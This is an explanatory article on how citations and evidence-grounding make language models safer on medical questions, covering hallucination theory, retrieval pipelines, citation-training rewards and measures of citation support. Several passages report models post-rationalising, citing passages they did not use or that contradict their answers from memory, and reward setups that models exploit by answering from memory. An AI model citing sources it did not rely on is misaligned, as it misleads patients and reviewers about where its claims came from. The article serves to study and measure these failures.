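# Citing sources and grounding answers in evidence to make language models safer on medical and mental health questions

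## What do attribution and evidence-grounding mean, and which errors are they meant to prevent?

Attribution and grounding are techniques for making language models' answers easier to check and less often wrong. Grounding means producing an answer from supplied evidence, such as a clinical guideline, instead of from the model's memory alone. Attribution means linking a statement in the answer to a source that a reader can inspect. Both techniques matter most when a wrong answer can injure someone, as in medicine, where physicians and patients now routinely turn to language models for advice (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., *First, do NOHARM*, 2025).

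### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a huge body of text during a first stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns. But a model can't work out a pet's birthday from patterns, so if it has to give one, it will produce a date that looks right. OpenAI calls the plausible but false statements that language models generate hallucinations.

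Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the technical paper behind that account, prove that such errors would arise even if every training text were correct. Their proof compares writing with sorting. Take a test set that is half valid sentences and half errors, and let the model do the sorting: a sentence counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Then

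err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of errors in the model's own output, err_sort is the share of test sentences that it sorts wrongly, |V|/|E| is the ratio of possible valid sentences to possible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. For birthdays the last two terms are small. One right date stands against 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Medicine contains facts of both kinds. Countless texts mention that aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, while a rare drug interaction known from one case report is closer to the birthday (though pharmacology supplies some pattern, which birthdays lack).

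Developers use a second stage, post-training, to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this by encouraging guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstention, which means declining to answer or stating that the evidence is insufficient. A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it. They would deduct points for mistakes. If the instructions ask for answers only above 90% confidence, a mistake should lose nine points. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another source of error in post-training, which rewards the responses that human raters like. Raters tend to like responses that agree with them.

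Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Xu and colleagues (2024) proved, in a formal model, that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and outputs "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Both points can be true, because such a program would be little use to a patient whose question is not on the list.

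In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues give two reasons why the stakes are higher in health. A wrong dose, drug interaction or diagnostic criterion can threaten a life, and patients often lack the knowledge to notice the mistake, whereas people who ask about their own trade can usually check the reply. Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination broadly, as any misleading medical content from a model. The narrower sense, a plausible falsehood, is more useful for judging citations because it separates false statements from the other ways an answer can mislead. Peng and Feng list some of these in *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026): obsolete evidence, omitted uncertainty, sources that don't support the claim, and advice that doesn't suit the person. They add that readers can mistake coherence, specificity and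 a confident tone for good evidence.

### Grounding and attribution apart

The original argument for showing evidence was that it saves users work. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) that without evidence, users must either accept a model's claims blindly or verify them alone. They trained a model to attach a word-for-word quotation to each answer, so that a reader could judge the claim without searching a whole web page. In *Citation* (2023), Huang and Chang made a comparison with search engines, where every result names the page it comes from and users can open it. A closed-book answer, which a model writes without retrieved documents, gives users no source to open.

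Grounding and attribution can each occur without the other. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model before the model answers. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of 134 papers, that standard RAG does not produce references by itself; developers have to add them. A chatbot can therefore provide grounding without attribution, for example by drafting a reply from a hospital's own dosing guideline and showing the patient only the reply. Attribution without grounding occurs when a model writes from memory and a second step then looks for documents that fit the finished text. The reader then sees references that the model did not use to write the answer.

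Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may already have "Berlin" in memory and attach a document that happens to agree. Its answer looks identical to one drawn from the document. If the document does support the statement, the difference hardly matters to a reader checking that one statement, but it matters more for the system as a whole. When a guideline lowers a maximum dose, an answer that depends on the guideline changes with it, while an answer from memory still gives the old dose.

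*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of when a source backs a statement. A sentence is "attributable to identified sources" if a typical listener, having read the passage the system supplies, would agree to "According to this passage, ..." followed by the sentence. Before applying the test, one has to spell out what the sentence means in context. Suppose a man who takes lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, asks about ibuprofen and gets the reply "It can raise the level in your blood." This means that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, and the passage has to back that full statement. A sentence whose meaning is unclear even in context fails the test, regardless of what is in the source.

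Under this strict test, an answer is not fully attributable if any part of it is unsupported, or if it uses misleading wording, leaves out needed context or slightly changes a detail. Simple inference is allowed, such as working out an age from two dates. From here on, "support" means what this test checks, which is that a source's content backs the statement, so a link alone is not enough.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge the quality of the source or factuality, which is whether the statements in an answer are correct. An example from Menick and colleagues shows that an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, their model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. Annotators in Rashkin and colleagues' procedure could also set aside any source that needed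 expert knowledge to understand. This practical limit is particularly relevant to medicine, because much of the medical literature needs such knowledge.

### Three questions to ask of a citation

Peng and Feng separate three questions that a reader can ask of any citation in a health answer:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support this particular claim?
- Is it adequate for this person's situation and for what the person means to do?

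A reader can usually check whether a cited work exists by spending a minute with a search engine or library catalogue. Wallat and colleagues consider fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, relatively easy to spot. To check whether a work supports a claim, someone has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, which is harder when the citation points to a forty-page guideline. Judging whether the evidence is adequate also requires knowing what kind of study it was, how old it is, which patients took part, who published it, and facts about the person asking that appear in no document.

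Suppose the man on lithium this time asks only what helps with back pain. The model answers that ibuprofen can relieve it and cites a real guideline that recommends exactly that. The source exists and supports the claim, but the answer is still inadequate for him, and nothing in his question or the answer would reveal why. Kalai and colleagues note that their definition of error excludes such cases, where the fact that makes a response wrong lies outside the conversation. A careful doctor would ask what else he takes, and adding a citation does not replace that question.

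Peng and Feng present their scheme as a conceptual analysis and state that nobody has validated it empirically. The three questions are distinct even without that validation, because a "yes" to one does not answer the next.

### Four ways for an answer to fail

The most obvious error that citations are meant to prevent is a false claim. For example, a chatbot might write that a healthy adult can take eight grams of paracetamol in a day, when the usual maximum is four. If the answer cites the package leaflet, anyone who reads the leaflet will see the lower figure. But if it cites a web page that repeats the wrong dose, a reader who checks will find that the source agrees with the answer, and will be worse off than before.

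Another error is citing the wrong source for a true claim. For example, an answer may correctly state that regular exercise can ease depression but cite a paper about exercise and blood pressure, or one that doesn't exist. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats this gap between a correct answer and its citations as a separate problem from factual error. A reader who looks up the source can detect the mismatch but can't infer from it that the claim is false. The harm is less direct, because the next claim may well be false and have the same kind of reference.

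Essential omissions are harder to catch. For example, someone might describe a sudden headache, the worst of their life, and ask what might help. The answer might recommend rest, fluids and a painkiller, with a sound reference for each, but leave out that such a headache can mean bleeding in the brain and needs emergency care. Wu and colleagues separate harms of commission, which come from recommending an inappropriate action, from harms of omission, which come from leaving out an appropriate one. They also score a hypothetical adviser who does nothing in every case, so that inaction counts as a harm. Checking factuality doesn't catch omissions, because an answer can leave out essential facts without saying anything false. Catching them requires checking completeness, which is whether an answer contains the facts that experts consider essential to it.

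Citations support the statements an answer makes, so they don't show what it leaves out. A reader might find a missing warning by reading the whole source, if the source includes it, but nothing in the answer gives them a reason to look. Citation scores can further obscure the problem. Wallat and colleagues ask that attribution be comprehensive, meaning that it should cover the key points in the answer, so an answer that omits the most important point can still fully meet that standard.

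The last failure is a true claim that harms the person who asked. A woman with an eating disorder asks how large a calorie deficit produces a given weekly weight loss, and the model gives an accurate figure from a public health website. Checking the source would only confirm the figure. In *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (2025), Parks, Travers and colleagues list "be safe" and "follow the evidence base" as separate criteria for mental health chatbots, and note that many conversations with these chatbots have no single right answer to compare a reply with. They work for Unmind, which has its own mental health chatbot. Of the three questions, only the one about adequacy applies to this case, and answering it requires recognising that the woman may have an eating disorder.

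### The argument for the techniques

The case for making health answers safer through evidence and citations is rarely written out in full. It needs five premises:

1. The evidence is sound. The documents in the corpus, the collection that the system searches, are correct and current.
2. The system finds the passages that bear on the question.
3. The model follows those passages when it writes.
4. The citation shows the reader which passage backs which statement.
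5. Someone opens the passage, understands it and compares it with the answer.

This route to safety works only if all five links hold, so that a false statement either never appears or someone catches it before anyone acts on it. As an illustration, if each link held 90% of the time and the links failed independently, all five would hold together in only about 59% of cases (0.9^5). Real failures are unlikely to be independent. An obscure question tends to have thin evidence, to be hard to search for, and to come from someone poorly placed to check the reply, so an average would overstate the system's reliability in the cases where people most need protection.

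Each link has a known weakness. Menick and colleagues reject relying on a list of trusted sources to ensure that the evidence is sound, because even good collections contain errors and no list covers every claim of interest. When the search finds nothing adequate, the model still has the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, because a guess scores better than an abstention. A model can follow a passage closely and still mislead, for instance by quoting the one study that later studies failed to replicate. Huang and Chang worry that readers will mistake a misinterpreted source for an authoritative endorsement, which would make a bad citation worse than none. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking references takes too much time or expertise, seeing them may be enough to persuade people to stop checking.

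If sound evidence, good search and a model that follows what it finds already make the answer correct, the patient is protected whether or not anyone opens a source. Grounding is supposed to prevent errors in this way, while attribution is supposed to expose the errors that remain by letting someone check the answer against the cited source. A developer may rely on prevention alone, but then the references on the screen don't protect the patient by themselves, and the developer needs other reasons to believe the answers are correct.

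Neither hope applies to every failure. The headache answer and the calorie figure can still be failures when all five premises hold: the documents are good, the passages are the right ones, the writing is faithful to them, the citations are exact, and a diligent reader finds every statement confirmed.

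## How does a language model find evidence and attach sources to an answer?

Suppose someone who takes the antidepressant sertraline has a headache and asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with sertraline?" According to Patient.info's *Can I take Sertraline and Ibuprofen together?*, the combination raises the risk of serious stomach bleeding, and paracetamol is usually the safer choice. Another Patient.info page, *Can I take Ibuprofen lysine and Sertraline together?*, attributes the bleeding risk to both drugs' effects on clotting. Sertraline lowers the serotonin that blood platelets need to stick together, while ibuprofen interferes with clotting directly and can irritate the stomach lining.

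A retrieval system has to find a passage with these facts among thousands or millions of others, give it to the model, and end with a link to the right page. (Some systems first decide whether to search at all.)

### Cutting documents into passages

Most RAG systems use short passages instead of whole pages because the prompt (the text the model receives) has limited room and readers can check a short passage more easily. Wallat and colleagues cut Wikipedia into pieces of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and put the page's title in front of each piece. The title helps because a passage may not name its subject. For example, Patient.info's page on ibuprofen contains the sentence "Taking these medicines together significantly increases your risk of serious stomach bleeding," which names neither drug. Without the title, a search for sertraline could miss this sentence, and a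 model that received it could not identify the medicines.

Text can also be lost before any cutting starts. In a plain-text copy of the NHS page on non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, the list of medicines that should follow the words "medicines such as:" is missing, and the text goes straight to advice about food and alcohol. A system that indexed this copy would store an official page without those interactions, and the stray colon would be the only sign that something was missing.

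Splitting a page into passages at the wrong point can cause a similar problem. One passage of *taking sertraline with other medicines*, from Ireland's health service (HSE), covers medicines that affect the heartbeat, other antidepressants, recreational drugs and St John's wort, but not ibuprofen. The system may retrieve only this passage for a question about taking sertraline with ibuprofen, because the subject matches. The model may then answer that the HSE lists no problem with ibuprofen, even if another part of the page does.

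### Searching by word and by meaning

Indexing prepares the passages so that the system doesn't have to go through all of them for every question. A keyword index lists, for each word, the passages that contain it. The standard formula for ranking the matches is BM25, which gives a passage d the following score for a question q:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · L))

The sum runs over the words t in the question. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, so "sertraline" counts for far more than "take". f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length relative to the average, and k and b are constants. Each further mention of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k = 1.2 and a passage of average length, one mention multiplies the word's weight by 1, two mentions by about 1.4, and ten by about 2.

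BM25 is fast and matches drug names exactly, but it can't match different words with the same meaning. A guideline that warns against combining "SSRIs" with "NSAIDs" covers a question about sertraline and ibuprofen, since sertraline is an SSRI and ibuprofen is an NSAID, yet it may contain neither name. Brand names and misspellings cause the same problem.

Searching by meaning avoids this problem. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the question's, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searched 24.6 million documents from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, with MedCPT, an embedding model trained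 on logs of PubMed searches.

Embeddings have roughly the opposite weakness to BM25, because they can match a question to a passage about a similar but different drug. Patient.info's *Can I take Naproxen and Sertraline together?* closely resembles the page on ibuprofen, so its embedding is probably very close to the question's. The mix-up is minor here, because naproxen is also an NSAID and carries the same bleeding risk. But the passage doesn't support a statement about ibuprofen, and two other similar drugs could call for opposite advice.

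Many systems therefore run both searches. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) merged the two lists of PubMed results by reciprocal rank fusion. This method usually gives each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. A passage ranked second in both lists scores 2/62 ≈ 0.0323, slightly more than a passage ranked first by keyword and fourth by meaning, which scores 1/61 + 1/64 ≈ 0.0320. The method favours passages that both searches rank highly, so it can push down a good passage that only one search found, such as the guideline on SSRIs and NSAIDs.

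A slower model then reranks the best candidates by comparing each one with the question in more detail. Wallat and colleagues took the top 30 passages from BM25, reranked them with the ColBERT v2 model, and kept five. A passage that BM25 ranked 28th could therefore still be kept, but one ranked 31st could not. Reranking also orders passages by how well they fit the question, which may differ from how much they matter to the person. The NHS's *What sertraline is for* includes a warning that sertraline may not suit people with a bleeding disorder. That passage could be the most important one for a user with such a disorder, but it would probably rank below any passage that mentions ibuprofen.

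Developers often don't know which step of their system fails. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of these systems in health care. Only 47 tested the retrieval step separately, and only 41 measured whether the answers kept to the evidence.

### From passages to a cited answer

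The system then numbers the remaining passages and places them in the prompt with the question and instructions. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) told their models to answer only from the numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one passage number, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. Their baseline model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), gave that reply to 17% to 37% of questions, depending on the dataset. In one dataset, all five passages supplied for a question came from the same document 37% of the time, so an answer with several references could look better supported than it was.

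As the model writes, both the passages and its training influence each word. It may copy the bleeding warning correctly and then add a dose from its training. It may shorten "usually a safer choice" to "safe", a change that matters to a reader with liver disease. It may also leave out a sentence, such as Patient.info's instruction that people whose asthma gets worse with aspirin should not take ibuprofen.

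Finally, software replaces each passage number with a link. A program can easily catch a number that belongs to no passage, but a number for the wrong passage, such as 3 instead of 2, is much harder to catch.

### Four designs

The simplest way to get citations is to have the model add references from memory, without searching. This needs no corpus and adds no delay. Wang and colleagues tried it on yes-or-no biomedical questions. Two open models, one of them specialised in medicine, produced references that were wrong, fabricated or badly formatted. OpenAI's GPT-4o formatted its references properly, but all of them dated from before 2018. Newer models may do better, but no model can cite from memory a safety notice published after its training ended.

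When a model cites retrieved passages as it writes, as in the pipeline above, the evidence can shape the answer, and every valid passage number leads to a real document. But the answer also depends on all the earlier steps. If the search missed the right passage, the model has to abstain, cite a weaker one or answer from memory.

A system can also write first and look for sources afterwards. An early example, RARR (Gao and colleagues, 2023), searches for evidence on the claims in a finished draft and revises the draft where the evidence conflicts with it. Writing first makes the search easier, because a specific claim such as "ibuprofen and sertraline together raise the risk of bleeding" is easier to match with a passage than a user's vague question. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets.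 On a dataset of fact-checking claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correct citations but covered only 27% of the expected sources, while citing afterwards scored 75% and covered 74%. The paper recommends citing afterwards for high-stakes uses because of this wider coverage.

Sources found after an answer is written can't improve it unless the system also revises the text. When Wang and colleagues attached PubMed documents to GPT-4o's finished answers, its accuracy stayed at about 88%, the same as when the model gave references from memory. They then developed a system that retrieves passages before writing the answer and searches again afterwards.

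In the most conservative design, the model writes almost nothing. The system matches the question to an answer that experts have already written and returns that text, perhaps lightly rephrased. For the sertraline question, it might return Patient.info's page, which also advises taking the two drugs with food if a doctor confirms that both are necessary, and lists the signs of bleeding that need immediate help. If clinicians have checked the page, they have also checked the answer, including warnings that a model might have cut. The main drawback is limited coverage, because someone has to write and maintain a page for every combination of drugs. Probably no page covers sertraline, ibuprofen and last year's stomach ulcer together. The search can also still pick the page on naproxen and return an accurate answer about the wrong drug. Rephrasing brings back some of the risks of free writing,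 so lighter changes preserve more of what the experts checked.

### Training models to cite

A capable model can produce citations when instructed to, but not necessarily good ones, so developers also train models to cite sources well. Early systems learned this from human preferences. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web through a text-only browser and collected quotations for its answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick and colleagues) attached quotations from search results. In both projects, people compared pairs of answers, and developers trained the model to produce the kind people preferred. This takes a lot of human work, and raters can prefer a convincing answer to a well-supported one.

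Recent systems mostly learn from automatic rewards. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. In the simplest version, the program scores only whether the final answer is correct.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to search clinical guidelines, drug databases and PubMed before answering medical exam questions. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model received the full reward for a correct answer whether or not it had used what it found, and answering from memory was easier.

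Their remedy makes the credit for a correct answer depend on the citations:

R = r_answer · gate + λ₁ · r_support + λ₂ · r_search + λ₃ · r_brevity

r_answer is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A separate model estimates how strongly each claim follows from the passages that it cites. If every claim clears a set minimum, r_support is the average of these estimates and the gate is 1. If even one claim falls short, the gate is 0 and r_support becomes a penalty. The last two terms reward searches that return relevant passages and penalise a large number of searches, and the λs are weights.

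Suppose an answer about sertraline contains three claims with support estimates of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.68, even though the third claim has almost no backing. If the gate requires at least 0.5 for every claim, the whole answer earns a penalty. Training with this reward cut the share of unsupported or uncited claims to 4.7%, and accuracy reached 75.1%. When Chen and colleagues removed the gate but kept r_support, the share was 12.8%. The full reward also raised the model's safety score on 1,000 consultations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, to 64.5 out of 100, compared with 51.3 for the model that learned from correct answers alone. Another language model graded these consultations, so clinicians still need to confirm the gain.

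Other papers divide the reward differently. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds credit for citations only when the final answer is right. A right answer with poor citations still earns part of the reward, which the gate in *MedAgent-R1* would withhold. *EvidenceRL* (2026), which concerns diagnosis, weights support from the evidence twice as heavily as correctness.

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models by grading their steps as well as their final answers. Clinicians helped design the grading criteria, which follow the stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the outcome. Across seven medical benchmarks, the resulting models scored on average 5.8 points higher than models that learned from correct answers alone. The approach is promising for health questions because grading how a model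 appraises and applies evidence comes closer to testing whether a source is adequate for a particular person, which checking only that the source supports the answer does not test.

All of these methods depend on what the grader accepts. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward that first checks whether each citation leads to a stored passage. A language model then rates each cited claim as fully, partially or not supported, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The grader in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar scale, but its instructions count a statement as fully supported when "most information" in it comes from the passage. The strict test of Rashkin and colleagues would reject such a statement, and in medicine the unsupported part may be the dose. *DEEPRUBRIC* also assigns 40% of the citation reward to format, so correctly formatted citations that support nothing could still earn points.

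### Did the model use the source it cites?

These rewards check whether a passage supports a claim, but not whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the claim came from that passage. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for when a model writes from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree. They consider citations unfaithful by design if a system adds them in a separate step after writing the answer. Saxena and colleagues recommended citing afterwards, but did not measure faithfulness. Citing while writing at least makes faithful citations possible.

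Wallat and colleagues tested how often a model cites a document without relying on its content. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG. The model first answered questions from real users, citing Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked again. The phrase adds no information, so a model that relied on content should ignore it. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it looked relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

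Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with smaller models. In one case, their baseline model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article was still in the prompt.

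Khan and Bhuyan also counted how often the model cites a document without any planted words. For documents that an answer already cites elsewhere, a loose count gives 100% before any planting, so a high raw figure can be meaningless. For relevant but uncited documents, the planted words drew the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on web texts. These figures are far below 57%, but the model was also different, so the counting method may explain only part of the gap. Three search agents built on the same baseline model and trained mainly with rewards for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model that cites a document containing the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

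Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoided this problem by replacing a number, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that relies on the passages should give the new number, and one that relies on memory should repeat the old one. Six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters kept the old number in 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers with the old number still included a citation, although the passages now contained a different number.

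A standard automatic tool for checking whether a source supports an answer did no better than chance at detecting them. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer, so the checker finds no mismatch. This explanation fits everyday use better than their own experiment, because after the edit no passage contained the old number. The checker therefore also missed a plain contradiction.

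Training may be able to make a model rely more on the evidence it retrieves. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 17 points in the model rewarded partly for supporting its answers with evidence, but by only 5 points in the model rewarded only for correct answers. They note that their reward enforces support but can't guarantee that a particular passage caused a particular claim.

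In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, to find out what triggers a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a sentence containing the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation relative to ending the sentence.

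Many parts of the model contributed, and the process began with matching names. Early layers detected that "Uganda" in the question also occurred in the document. Copying the internal values at that one word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts involved could restore more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. The researchers conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering instead of following from it.

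This evidence comes from one small model given one short document at a time, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer. The irrelevant sentences they used were also about other subjects. A document that mentions Uganda without giving its capital would be a more informative test, because many medical documents mention a subject without answering the question asked about it. The HSE passage, for example, mentions sertraline repeatedly but never mentions ibuprofen, so a model that cites by matching names might well cite it for a claim about both drugs.

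### When a source changes

Faithfulness matters when a publisher corrects or withdraws a source. If the NHS changed its advice on taking ibuprofen with sertraline, the developer would first have to replace the old passages in the index and any copies of them. Ireland's HSE page is adapted from NHS text and isn't due for its next review until July 2027, so it could lag behind the correction.

Even when the index is current, a model answering from memory may repeat old advice while linking to the corrected official page. The risk is greatest for well-known facts. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Abbas and colleagues found that 13% of answers ignored the edited passage when the model could give the original value unaided, compared with 3% when it could not. Most answers followed the edit even for familiar facts, but long-standing medical advice is especially easy for a model to recall because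 so many training texts repeat it. In about a quarter of cases, their 14-billion-parameter model gave the new value but objected that the source seemed wrong. Such an objection is useful when the source is false, but it would undermine a genuine correction.

When a journal retracts a paper, a developer will want to find every past answer that relied on it. If the citations name the sources the model actually used, searching the logs for the paper gives a usable list. If the system added citations after writing the answers, the list will include answers that didn't rely on the paper and miss answers that drew on what the model learned from it in training but cited something else. Deleting the paper from the corpus doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

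To test whether a model is answering from memory instead of from the passages it was given, a developer can change a fact in the passages, ask again, and check whether the answer changes to match, as Abbas and colleagues did. They also tried to detect answers from memory without asking again, but at best 45% of the answers their detector flagged came from memory.

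## How often do the cited sources exist and support the medical claims?

Researchers can answer two of Peng and Feng's three questions about citations by counting how many of the sources exist and how many support the claims. They collect many answers, look up the cited sources and compare them with the claims in the answers. The results vary widely. Some models can search and others can't, and research teams count in different ways.

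### Measuring support

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built a program called SourceCheckup because it would be too expensive to have doctors check tens of thousands of citations by hand. A language model first splits an answer into statements. For example, one answer said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic variant develop disease from iron overload. The program split that sentence into two statements, since a source could support one figure without the other. The program then downloads every page the answer links to, and GPT-4 judges each statement against each page.

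Studies of this kind mostly report some of these four measures:

- **Statement-level support** is the share of statements that at least one source in the same answer backs.
- **Response-level support** is the share of answers in which every statement has such backing.
- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that have full backing from the citations attached to them.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that back the statement they are attached to.

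Suppose a chatbot answers the question about sertraline and ibuprofen in five statements and cites three pages. Page A covers the interaction between the two drugs, page B covers the side effects of sertraline, and page C covers the causes of headaches.

| Statement | Pages cited | Page that backs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Taking the two together raises the risk of stomach bleeding. | A, C | A |
| 2. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. | A | A |
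| 3. The usual maximum dose of paracetamol for adults is 4 grams a day. | B | none |
| 4. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding. | A, B | A |
| 5. Anyone who has to take both should take them with food. | none | A |

Page A backs four of the five statements, so statement-level support is 80%. Statement 3 has no backing, so the whole answer counts as a zero in response-level support. Citation recall is 60%, because only statements 1, 2 and 4 have a citation that backs them. The answer contains six citations, counting each page once per statement, and three of them back the statement they are attached to, so citation precision is 50%. Some studies leave uncited statements out of the count. Doing so here would raise recall to 75%, but a chatbot could then improve its score by citing nothing for its shakiest claims.

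All five statements are correct, so none of these figures measures factuality. Statement 3 fails only because the chatbot attached the wrong page.

Wu and colleagues chose the generous measure because they often couldn't tell which source belonged to which statement. Some models put a footnote after each statement, while others list their links at the end. SourceCheckup therefore counts a statement as supported if any page cited in the answer supports it, and irrelevant pages don't lower the score.

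A much weaker test is only whether a source contradicts the claim. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) applied this test to 200 citations from a system for rare diseases and found contradictions in 1%. Sources that don't address the claim also pass this test, so the 1% can't be compared with a support rate.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Three doctors checked 284 of SourceCheckup's comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, and the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. GPT-4 had also written the answers being checked, so Wu and colleagues tested it on 100 comparisons from another company's model, Claude 2.1. They found 89% agreement and no sign that GPT-4 favoured its own answers.

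But running a large model on every citation is expensive. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two small judge models, with 3 billion parameters each, on 1.5 million examples built from PubMed. GPT-4o-mini wrote claims that a given article would back or refute, a search found other articles on the same subject, and a panel of larger models voted on whether each article backed the claim. The small judges read only an article's title and abstract, then rate its support for the claim from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement).

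On five test sets with 14,274 pairs of claims and articles, the small judge models averaged 73% accuracy, up from about 51% before this training. GPT-5 and other large models scored between 72% and 74%. A hospital could therefore run a small judge on its own computers with almost no loss of accuracy.

Problems with the answer keys partly explain why a judge scored only 73%. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the small judges' apparent mistakes and found that in 139, either the verdict was defensible or the claim itself was faulty. One claim listed four treatments as effective for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the article covered only two. The judge called this partial agreement, while the answer key listed it as neutral.

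People find such cases hard too. Three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 pairs on the five-point scale, and their individual ratings matched the verdict they later agreed on for 54, 57 and 69 pairs.

A percentage of agreement also hides the direction of the mistakes. A judge that is too strict makes citations look worse than they are, and a lenient one makes them look better. If researchers have checked some verdicts by hand, they can correct for this:

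p = (m + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here p is the true share of statements with support, and m is the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share a of the supported statements and rejects a share b of the unsupported ones. The formula follows because m is the sum of the supported statements it accepts, p · a, and the unsupported ones it wrongly accepts, (1 − p) · (1 − b). Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

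Suppose a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 statements, and hand-checking shows that it accepts 80% of supported statements (a = 0.8) and rejects 90% of unsupported ones (b = 0.9). The corrected share of supported statements is then p = (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, compared with the 60% that the judge accepted. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) corrected for judge error in their audit of Google's AI-written search summaries, which brought their estimate of support to 56.7%.

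The corrected figure is only as reliable as the hand-check. If a were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the same 600 acceptances would imply 83%. A team that checks 50 well-supported statements can't reliably tell 0.7 from 0.8, because the two values correspond to 35 and 40 correct verdicts.

A strict judge lowers response-level support more than statement-level support, because one wrong rejection fails the whole answer. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of supported statements, independently of one another, would fail about a quarter of fully supported six-statement answers (1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26).

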